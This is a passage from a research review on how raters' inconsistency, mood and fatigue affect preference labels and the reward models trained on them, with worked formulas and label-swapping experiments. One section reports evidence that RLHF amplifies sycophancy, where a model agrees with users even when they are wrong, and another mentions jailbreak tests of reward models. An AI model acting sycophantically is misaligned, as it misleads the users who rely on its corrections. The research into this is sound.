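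Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain such results, because Li and colleagues had excluded people who failed attention checks. This argument is weak because attention checks miss many occasional lapses, but the table supports the same conclusion better. A rater who lost concentration and put the slider in a random place would be more than 30 points from their usual score about 64% of the time on the Goldman Sachs prompts, and 40% to 50% of the time on the reactor prompts. Random lapses should therefore produce at least as many large gaps on the Goldman Sachs prompts, but large gaps were far rarer on those prompts. Something about the reactor prompts made people's scores less stable.

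Wording could explain the different scores, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, but the prompts may also have deserved different scores. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and keeping at most two. Two very similar prompts in the final set may therefore be versions the model wrote to differ in harm.

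The reactor prompts look like an example. One explicitly asks to ignore alarms, and raters scored it 15 points higher on average. If they had been reacting at random, the differences should mostly have cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues also treated the two app prompts as equal, although one specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them" and a stated safe purpose should lower the harm score under their own rules. They note that one researcher made all these judgments and that independent validation would help.

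For the other four pairs, they decided which prompt was more harmful and found that 31 of 392 ratings (7.9%) contradicted that ordering by more than 15 points. They interpret these ratings as non-attitudes. In one case, the rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those scores are hard to defend on any view, but the rater could have misread a prompt, which would make the answer an error.

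Other "wrong" answers may be reasonable. In a pair about self-injury, the researchers expected a lower score for the prompt in which the user wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. A rater might instead worry that this user is personally in danger. This pair had the highest share of "wrong" answers, at 11.2%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) scored equivalent wordings at least 15 points apart.

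### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency biases safety labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

However, "inconsistency" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

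inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that rater's scores

One measure of a rater's consistency is how much their scores vary across different prompts on one theme. Suppose a rater gives five self-harm prompts scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from a health question to a dangerous request, while another rater gives all five a 90. The second rater counts as perfectly consistent, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should often vary within a theme.

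The limits of the scale could also create part of the link with lower harm scores. A strict rater who scores most self-harm prompts between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, while a more permissive rater might spread the same prompts between 40 and 80. Dividing by each rater's overall variance only partly corrects for this. The strict rater may still score ordinary questions near zero, so their scores would vary a lot overall but very little within the self-harm theme.

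The 18.6% also appears to combine two comparisons. The paper's simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority view on whether the score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7%). These add up to 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, so removing the less consistent half seems to have reversed 11% of the labels.

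Researchers should compare the 11% with the share of labels that change when they remove a random half of the raters, because removing any half can change close majorities. A changed label also isn't necessarily a better one.

The ratios provide some evidence against widespread non-attitudes. Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than in random sets of prompts, which suggests the raters were responding to the content. The ratios also formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratios.

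### Failing to notice a swapped choice

A different kind of experiment tests whether people keep track of their own preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many explained why they liked a face they had turned down.

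In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from the dataset collected by Bai and colleagues. After some choices, participants saw a new page with the response they had chosen, under a heading that said they had selected it, and were asked why. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the same heading.

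Participants identified the swap in 18 of the 200 trials. In the other 91%, they either didn't notice it or didn't mention it. One participant chose an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap happened after the participant had chosen, so the original click still recorded their choice correctly, and the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Ordinary labelling software doesn't exchange the responses afterwards, and a rater who could see both responses would probably notice a swap more often. Wu also studied reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels, but the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are reversed in practice.

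The reasons participants gave are more informative about their preferences:

| Participant's explanation | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 trials, participants didn't mention the swap but gave a reason that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though it was no longer visible. They may have started typing from memory without rereading the page. The 42 explanations that matched the swapped response are stronger evidence that people can defend a choice they didn't make.

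The method may also undercount detection. A detection counted only if the participant explicitly said that the page showed the wrong response, and AI models did the initial coding. Someone who noticed a swap but took it for a software fault might have said nothing. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine described the manipulation in the questionnaire without having objected during the task.

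The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices weakly, which fits all three explanations for a reversal. A rater could fail to notice a swap if they had a settled preference but trusted the page, if they had constructed the preference a moment earlier, or if they never had one. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

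To learn more, we need to know what participants would choose next. Wu leaves repeated choices to future research, but cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which people who were led to believe they had chosen a face became more likely to choose it later. This fits the idea that people construct preferences, since a settled preference for a face shouldn't depend on falsely believing one had chosen it.

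### When scores and choices conflict

The format of a question can affect the answer in a similar way. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. In most of these reversals, people chose the gamble with the better chance of winning and put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Random errors should have produced reversals in both directions, so this was strong evidence that the question helped to create the preference.

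In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found that separate scores and direct comparisons conflicted 58% of the time. This was an early sign that preference labels depend on how developers collect them, but it didn't show individuals contradicting themselves, because thirteen people gave the scores and a different thirteen made the comparisons. Each result also combined three people's answers.

Most of the conflicts involved ties. The scores and comparisons favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The two formats conflicted in about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. The responses in these conflicting pairs tended to have closer scores, as we would expect if people had only weak preferences between them.

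Bansal and colleagues then tried a third format, in which raters saw both responses side by side and scored each one. The preferences implied by these scores also conflicted with those from separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. This suggests that using numbers instead of choices isn't the main cause of the conflict. Seeing the responses together may change what raters pay attention to, although differences between raters and ordinary inconsistency could also contribute.

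Dsouza and Kovatchev's later study is better evidence about individuals because the same people used both formats. These people gave opposite preferences in the two formats in about 12% of cases, though the change of format may not have caused all of these reversals.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers can better distinguish error from the lack of a settled preference by changing the conditions than by counting reversals. Suppose one response in each pair is more accurate and the other is kinder. The researcher asks raters to think about accuracy before some sessions and about kindness before others. Each rater sees every pair at least twice under each condition.

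| Test | Settled preference with errors | Preference built on the spot | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat under the same condition | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | The same answer about half the time |
| Switch from accuracy to kindness | Little change | More choices of the kinder response | Random, or follows the instruction |
| Allow more time to check | Fewer reversals | Reversals between conditions remain | Little change |
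| Offer "no preference" | Raters seldom use it | Raters sometimes use it | Raters often use it |

These are tendencies, and some cases will remain ambiguous. A rater with no preference might follow any hint in the instructions and look like someone who constructs preferences. A rater can also be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one the developer intended, such as by always treating "helpful" as "informative". Asking raters to explain their choices won't resolve the ambiguity either, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made.

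More repeats would help to distinguish weak preferences from a mixture of settled preferences and coin tosses. If the two raters with a self-agreement of 62.5% judged every pair two or three times, we would expect both to give the same answer every time on the same share of pairs. With eight judgments, the rater with a weak preference about everything would do so on about 10% of pairs, compared with 26% for the rater who has settled preferences on a quarter of them. Eight judgments per pair is a lot to ask, but researchers could use a small set of pairs and spread the judgments over several weeks.

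Existing data on repeated judgments allow a rough test of whether mild preferences are non-attitudes, meaning answers given without a settled preference. If participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had answered at random when they rejudged pairs they had first marked "slightly better," there would have been only about a 4% chance of their repeating at least as many of their original choices as they did. Some of these mild preferences were therefore probably real.

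## What does within-rater variation do to a reward model?

Random reversals shrink the differences between a reward model's scores but usually leave the better response ahead, and more labels can make up for much of the damage. More labels don't help when a rater's state consistently favours one kind of response, because the reward model then learns that preference too. Researchers have tested the effect of random reversals by deliberately swapping labels, but the evidence that raters' states affect reward models is still mainly theoretical.

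### Random flips

A random flip is a recorded label that is the reverse of the rater's usual answer, for reasons unrelated to the content of the texts. Suppose a share P of raters usually prefer response A to response B, and a share ε of the labels are random flips. The share of labels that favour A is then:

observed share = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If P is 0.9 and the flip rate ε is 0.15, only 78% of the labels favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.78 / 0.22), or 1.27. Without flips, the lead would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. A flip rate of 15% is realistic, since it corresponds to a self-agreement of about 74%.

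| Raters who usually prefer A | Score gap without flips | Labels for A with 15% flips | Score gap with 15% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

Flips shrink large gaps the most. With 15% flips, no gap can exceed 1.73, so the reward model can't learn that one response is vastly better than another. It still ranks the two responses correctly as long as the flip rate ε is below one half.

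Inattention fits the same formula. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that a rater judges some items carefully and guesses at random on the rest. Half of the guesses match the rater's usual answer by chance, so a rater who guesses on 30% of items has a flip rate of 15%.

Because of flips, developers also need more labels to reach the same accuracy. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They prove that the error of their corrected version is at most proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of labels. To cancel the effect of flips, a developer would therefore need about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or roughly twice as many for ε = 0.15 and six times as many for ε = 0.30. These multiples are only a rough guide because the result is an upper bound.

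The flip rate probably varies from pair to pair, and this can change how the reward model ranks responses. Suppose 90% of raters usually prefer A to a third response, C, and 80% usually prefer B to C. A is very long, so raters lose concentration and flip 30% of their labels when comparing it with C, but they flip only 5% when comparing B with C. A then wins 66% of its recorded comparisons with C, and B wins 77%. If nobody compares A and B directly, the reward model will score B higher.

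Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week. They show that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then with unlimited data the reward model ranks the responses by their average value to the raters. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the long response's labels are noisier than those of the other responses.

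### How a rater's state enters a label

Besides adding noise, a state such as stress or tiredness can, like mood, make a rater harsher towards every response and change how much the rater values a feature such as warmth or length. When the rater compares two responses in one sitting, the harshness cancels out but the change in what the rater values remains. If the rater scores the two responses on separate occasions, both effects remain.

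In this example with invented numbers, a user who has just lost their job asks a chatbot what to do. Response A is warm but vague, and response B is thorough but plain. The rater usually gives A a 4.0 and B a 4.5. On a stressful day, the rater scores both responses one point lower but gives A an extra 0.8 points for its warmth.

| When the rater judges | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on an ordinary day | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
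| Both on a stressful day | 3.8 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| A on an ordinary day, B on a stressful day | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| A on a stressful day, B on an ordinary day | 3.8 | 4.5 | −0.7 |

When the rater judges both responses on a stressful day, A wins because of its warmth, and the harshness makes no difference. If we treat the differences in score as Bradley–Terry score gaps, the chance of choosing A rises from 38% on an ordinary day to 57% on a stressful one. When the rater scores the responses on different days, the harshness matters a lot, and A wins by 0.5 points if only B is scored harshly.

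Harshness is still easier to fix. It averages out over many scores if the rater is equally likely to score either response on a calm or a stressful day, but not if raters score one model's responses in a calm month and another's in a stressful month. The preference for warmth doesn't average out in either case.

Comparisons have their own disadvantage, because a simple choice doesn't record how much better one response was. Suppose a rater finds A better by 0.5 points on four days out of five, but finds B better by 4 points on the fifth, when they are anxious and value its warnings. The comparisons favour A by four to one, while the average scores favour B by 0.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that training on scores recovers the average evaluation, whereas training on comparisons ranks each response by how often it beats the others.

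### When state effects average out

State effects average out when they push in opposite directions about equally often. In the job-loss example, suppose a third of the comparisons come from days that change how much the rater values warmth. If half of those days add 0.8 points for warmth and half subtract 0.8, the learned gap in favour of B is 0.48, close to the usual 0.5. If all of them add 0.8, the gap falls to 0.23, and collecting more labels from the same mixture of days will not restore it.

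Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how such a shift would affect a reward model. If a state moves the overall preference for A from 50% to 53%, the learned score gap moves by 0.12. This hardly matters for one pair, but if it happens across thousands of conversations about distressing subjects, the reward model scores every response of the favoured kind slightly higher.

Raters at one company share working conditions and may all have a bad week together, so their labels contain less independent information than their number suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, 10,000 raters in the same five groups would provide as much as about 50. Hiring more people in the same offices would add almost no information, but collecting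 labels from more groups or over more weeks would help. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so 0.1 is a guess.

Training the language model can then enlarge a small bias. Under ideal optimization, an extra score gap of Δr multiplies the odds of writing one response instead of the other by:

exp(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. For a gap of 0.12, the odds rise by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triple if λ is 0.1. Random flips have the opposite effect, since smaller score gaps change the language model less. A developer who responds by lowering the penalty would also strengthen any bias the reward model has learned.

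*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides evidence that this kind of amplification happens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

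They then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. Raising N made the selected response more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward model leads to biased output, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. It could have come from raters who shared the user's mistake and so favoured agreement whatever their mood.

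Shapira and colleagues also show that responses with a given feature can win most comparisons without scoring higher on average. Suppose raters compare ten warm responses with the same plain one. Nine each beat it 60% of the time, but the tenth is dangerously wrong and wins only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the nine each score 0.41 above the plain response and the tenth scores 4.60 below it, so the warm responses score lower on average than the plain one. We therefore can't predict the direction of a learned bias just by counting how often raters choose warm responses.

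The clearest evidence that labelling conditions affect a reward model comes from raters' instructions. In the dataset collected by Bai and colleagues, raters chose the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. The two parts contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Mood would presumably have a much weaker effect than an explicit instruction.

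### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment appears in the previous section, also measured how reversed labels affect reward models. He made five versions of a set of 160,800 training comparisons from the Bai dataset, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons whose labels he left unchanged.

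The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at about 16.3% swaps for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts that any gap will halve at 25% flips or fewer, so the larger model evidently doesn't follow it closely. Reward models used in practice are often larger still and may tolerate more swaps, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

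Accuracy fell much more slowly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a score gap can halve without affecting it.

With 10% swaps, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model preferred a different response from the original model in about 11% of the test comparisons. Roughly 6% of the comparisons must therefore have gone from matching the label to contradicting it, and 5% from contradicting it to matching it. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two training runs on identical labels.

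*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original training labels, 80.4% when 25% of them were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. About half of random labels match the originals by chance, so making half the labels random is roughly equivalent to swapping 25% of them in Wu's experiment. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions, perhaps because the right answer to a safety question is often more obvious.

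Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. In one version he swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and in another the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its preference in 40% of test comparisons after the close swaps and 23% after the clear ones.

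Raters mostly reverse themselves on close pairs, but these ordinary reversals are probably much less harmful than this test suggests. Wu reversed every label in the group, which creates a consistent pattern of wrong answers. Raters who can't decide between two responses would reverse only about half of the labels. If raters are evenly split on a pair, random flips don't change the expected result.

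The result is also hard to reconcile with an earlier study of the same dataset. Wang and colleagues sorted the comparisons by how strongly ten reward models agreed with the label, then trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the near-ties were only about 50% accurate, so a model seems to learn almost nothing from those labels. It isn't clear why reversing them would do so much damage in Wu's experiment.

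To test the effect on a chatbot's output, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Selection improved this score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on intact labels. When half of the labels were swapped, it improved the score by almost nothing, as expected, since such labels contain no information.

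The corrupted reward models' own scores rose with N at every level of corruption. This is expected, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be larger than a single score even if all of them are random. A developer therefore can't detect a useless reward model by checking whether selection raises its scores.

Wu suggests that models trained on corrupted labels rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped, but was 0.15 when 50% were swapped. For the 50% case, Wu emphasizes a different measure, a rank correlation of 0.39, which isn't directly comparable with the original 0.16. The evidence for greater reliance on length is therefore reasonable up to 30% swaps and less clear beyond that.

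The experiments provide only limited evidence about real raters. The swaps were artificial, so they don't reproduce the way people change their answers. The judge was also a model trained on the original labels, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of those labels were noise even before he swapped any. If the judge shares a fault with the models it evaluates, such as a bias toward long responses, that fault would appear as an improvement in the results.

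### Why a perfect model can't score 100%

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with human labels that it hasn't seen. If those labels match the raters' usual answers only 85% of the time, a model that predicts every usual answer perfectly will score 85%. More generally, if a model predicts the usual answer with probability a and the label matches it with probability p, then:

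measured accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A model that predicts 80% of usual answers would score 71% against these labels. Measured differences between models also shrink, so an improvement from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 71% to 78%.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants agreed with themselves on 73.9% of "much better" preferences. This implies that even these firm labels match participants' usual answers only about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would probably score well below 100% on them.

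Reversing the formula to correct a model's measured accuracy can give too high a figure, because raters and reward models both tend to make mistakes on difficult pairs. Suppose half of the test pairs are easy, and both the labels and the model are always right about them. On the other half, labels match the usual answer 70% of the time and the model predicts it 60% of the time. The model's true accuracy is 80% and its measured accuracy is 77%, but the reversed formula would give 89%.

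*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, uses disagreement between five designers to estimate upper limits on a model's accuracy. On average, 74.1% of the votes went to the more popular design, so a model that always picked that design would match an individual vote 74.1% of the time. A model that was right about every clear pair and guessed on the closely split ones would match the majority 76.7% of the time, which implies that almost half of the pairs were closely split.

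*TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, since test answers may have leaked into the training data. The warning is useful, but it assumes that nobody can predict the majority's choice on a closely split pair. The 78% threshold also doesn't distinguish between designers with lasting differences in taste and designers who would change their own answers if asked again. If most of the disagreement came from taste, a model fitted to each designer's taste could exceed the 74.1% ceiling for individual votes.

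A shared state has the opposite effect, making a reward model look better than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels. If stress makes those raters favour warm but vague answers in both sets, a reward model that learns this preference will score higher on the test labels. To detect the bias, the developer would need test labels from people working under different conditions.

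### Bad judges or noisy votes?

Developers often use several AI models to judge chatbot responses and compare their verdicts with human votes. When all the models disagree with the human, the reason may be that the human vote is unusual rather than that the models share a bias.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested AI judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Each comparison has one user's vote. In 2,351 of them, three inexpensive judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the user in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

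Noisy votes alone could produce these numbers. Suppose each judge has an 85% chance of picking the response most users would prefer, the judges' mistakes are independent, and the recorded vote goes against most users 25% of the time. When the vote goes against most users, all three judges are likely to disagree with it because each is likely to be right. All three would then disagree with the vote in 15.6% of comparisons, while a calculation that treats their disagreements as independent would predict 3.4%. These figures are almost identical to the real ones, even though these judges share no bias.

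The example doesn't show that the real judges are unbiased. Han and Kim say their data can't separate shared bias from noise in the votes, although they offer some evidence that noise matters. When they combined the votes for each pair of chatbots, the three judges jointly reached the wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner. But the 25% in the example would include users with unusual tastes as well as users who would change their vote the next day.

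They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve AI models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. Most of the judges favoured their own responses and those of related models, and the users' votes were noisy, so the 39.4% disagreement is not an error rate for either side.

Noise in single votes matters less for ranking chatbots than for checking individual verdicts. In Han and Kim's data, 25 votes were enough to identify the better-liked chatbot reliably in 15 of 23 pairs, and 50 were enough in another seven. Collecting more votes would not remove a bias that many voters share.

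The same ambiguity affects attempts to count bad labels in training data. The average score from Wang and colleagues' ten reward models favored the rejected response in about 25% of the training comparisons from the Bai dataset. Some of these labels look like mistakes, such as one where the rater chose "That's a tough one" over practical advice on how to study for a test. But all ten models learned from the same labels, so they could share errors. Wang and colleagues also compared the labels with GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the labels that the models' scores contradicted most strongly. This makes it more likely that many of those labels are wrong, but GPT-4's preferences may also differ from the raters'.

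Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flags suspicious labels to estimate a much higher noise rate of 39% for the same dataset in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. This can't be the rate of random flips, because a perfect model would then match only 61% of the labels, and Wu's smaller model matched about two-thirds. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training comparisons, so they apparently treated each response as a separate item labelled good or bad. The better of two poor responses would then count as good, and the software could flag it even though the rater made no mistake.

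### From mood and fatigue to a trained model

No study found so far has measured raters' mood or fatigue, linked it to their preference labels and shown its effect on a reward model trained on those labels. The experiments on mood and grading changed people's moods but did not train a reward model. Wu trained reward models, but a computer chose which labels to reverse. Pan and colleagues name fatigue as a cause of inconsistent labels but do not measure it.

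Mortágua comes close to testing how within-rater variation affects a reward model. She studied the effect of mood and fatigue on trained classifiers, though only with simulated annotators. The classifiers' accuracy improved by less than the labels did, which fits the finding that models tolerate a fair amount of random error.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 photographs in sequence. Some workers' accuracy changed considerably as they went. One was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers selected three such workers and used their patterns to simulate changing experts in training. The researchers had no measure of mood or fatigue. Photographs of cats and lorries also have correct labels, unlike most preference comparisons.

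The effect would be easier to detect in raters' choices than in a finished reward model. If a state raises raters' preference for one kind of response from 50% to 65%, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 170 comparisons made in that state and 170 made outside it. If only 20% of a dataset's labels come from raters in that state, the preference across the dataset shifts by 3 percentage points, and the same chance of detection would require about 4,400 comparisons from that dataset and another 4,400 from an unaffected one. Both figures assume independent comparisons, so a real study would need more.

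## How can labels be collected to reveal or reduce the variation?

A developer can measure within-rater variability by hiding a few hundred repeated comparisons among raters' ordinary work, which adds little to the cost of a large dataset. Reducing the variability is harder. A label from a new person usually helps more than a second label from the same person, and there is only weak evidence that any labeling format or AI judge solves the problem.

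### A repeat study inside ordinary labelling

A workable design needs no special sessions:

1. Pick the repeats at random from each rater's own earlier comparisons. If close calls are of special interest, sample them separately and report them separately.
2. Show each repeat on a different day, about a week later, among at least nine new pairs for every old one. Raters should know when they take the job that some pairs will recur, but not which.
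3. Keep the instructions and format the same, reshuffle the sides, and count whether the rater chose the same response.
4. Record a code for the rater, the time, the position in the session, the time since the last break and the pairs that came just before.
5. At the end of each session, ask how pleasant or unpleasant the rater feels and how tired they are, on two short scales.

The number of repeats depends on how precise the answer needs to be. If self-agreement is s and there are N independent repeats, the 95% margin of error is about:

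1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / N)

| Repeats | Margin of error if self-agreement is 68% |
|---|---|
| 75 | ±10.6 points |
| 200 | ±6.5 points |
| 400 | ±4.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points |

Repeating 400 comparisons in a dataset of 40,000 would add 1% to the work. The repeats should come from many raters, because some are more consistent than others. If raters' true self-agreement has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 400 repeats give a margin of error of 6.7 points when spread across ten raters and 5.1 points when spread across forty. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only ten of the study's 87 participants.

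Four hundred repeats are enough to estimate overall self-agreement but not for most comparisons between conditions. A developer would need about 490 repeats under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in self-agreement from 68% to 76%. The answers about mood and tiredness are therefore more useful for testing whether raters choose a different kind of response on bad days, because that test needs far fewer comparisons.

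Some raters won't come back to label the same items again. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, had people take the same face-matching test once a week for three weeks. They had usable data from 118 people in the first week but only 83 by the third, although they had raised the payment from £1.10 to £1.50 per session. At that rate, a developer who wants 400 repeats would need to plan for about 570, and the drop-outs could still make raters look more consistent than they are.

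This design doesn't work for ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and click the one they like. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a company can't control what users ask or require them to answer twice. They suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other, and tracking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer:

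P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5.

The company has to know μ from another source, because a 60% rate could also come from a fully attentive user when μ is 0.6, or from a user with an η of 0.2 when μ is 1. Even if the company knows that μ is 0.7, it needs about 47 choices to distinguish a fully attentive user from a random clicker with reasonable confidence. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive, so filtering on η could remove unusual tastes along with careless clicks.

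### The same person again, or someone new?

Suppose a developer can afford two labels for an item. If n raters each score it k times, the variance of the average score is:

variance = σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nk)

Here σ²_between is the variance between raters' usual scores for the item, and σ²_within is the within-rater variance, as before. If both are 1, the options compare as follows:

| Raters | Labels from each | Variance of the average |
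|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

For a fixed number of labels, the within-rater term is the same however the developer divides them among raters, but the between-rater term shrinks only when more people rate the item. A thousand scores from one rater would still leave a variance of about 1, no better than one score from each of two people.

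The gap can be larger with real data. In Leder and colleagues' artwork ratings, stable personal taste accounted for about twice as much variance as the residual. If the smaller sources of variance are ignored, a second rating from the same woman would have reduced the variance of an artwork's average score by about 16%, while adding a rating from another woman would have reduced it by 50%.

The formula assumes that the raters are equally consistent and that their temporary errors are independent. The errors aren't independent if the raters share a mood or a bad week. A new rater is also a poor choice if they don't understand the subject.

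Experiments on the "crowd within" address the same question using tasks with right answers. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging reduced the mean squared error of the first guess by 8% when the second guess came immediately and by 18% when it came three weeks later, according to figures compiled in *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014). Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that averaging helped at both intervals.

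Carragher and Hancock compared repeated answers from the same person with answers from different people. Participants used a six-point scale, from "definitely different" to "definitely same", to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs three times in a single session.

| Answers averaged | From the same person | From different people |
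|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% correct | 81.8% correct |
| 2 | 82.8% correct | 84.9% correct |
| 3 | 84.0% correct | 88.5% correct |

A third answer from the same person was still less useful than one answer from someone else. Waiting a week between attempts made no clear difference, with accuracy of 83.9% for three answers from one person and 88.5% for answers from three people. This casts some doubt on Vul and Pashler's finding that a delay brings extra benefit.

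Spacing the sessions did reduce a drift toward answering "same". When participants did everything in one session, they answered "same" more and more often, and their accuracy on photographs of different people fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. Over three weekly sessions, it fell only from 77.3% to 74.6%. A repeat study run in one afternoon could therefore cause the drift it measures.

Changing the question can get more information from one person. In *On an effective and efficient method*, participants made an estimate, then made another from someone else's point of view. The average of the two was more accurate than the first estimate for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but it was not more accurate than the average of two people's estimates. For preference labels, this method also changes what the developer measures, because a guess about someone else's preference isn't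 the rater's own preference.

For most training data, the extra label should come from a new person. Asking the same person again is still necessary when a developer wants to measure how much of the disagreement is within raters, when a subject has only one or two qualified raters, or when a personalized assistant is supposed to learn one user's taste.

Repeating a question can help a lot when a rater's answers vary independently. If a rater gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 90% of the time. Two answers to an A-or-B question are less useful, since the second can only match the first or produce a tie.

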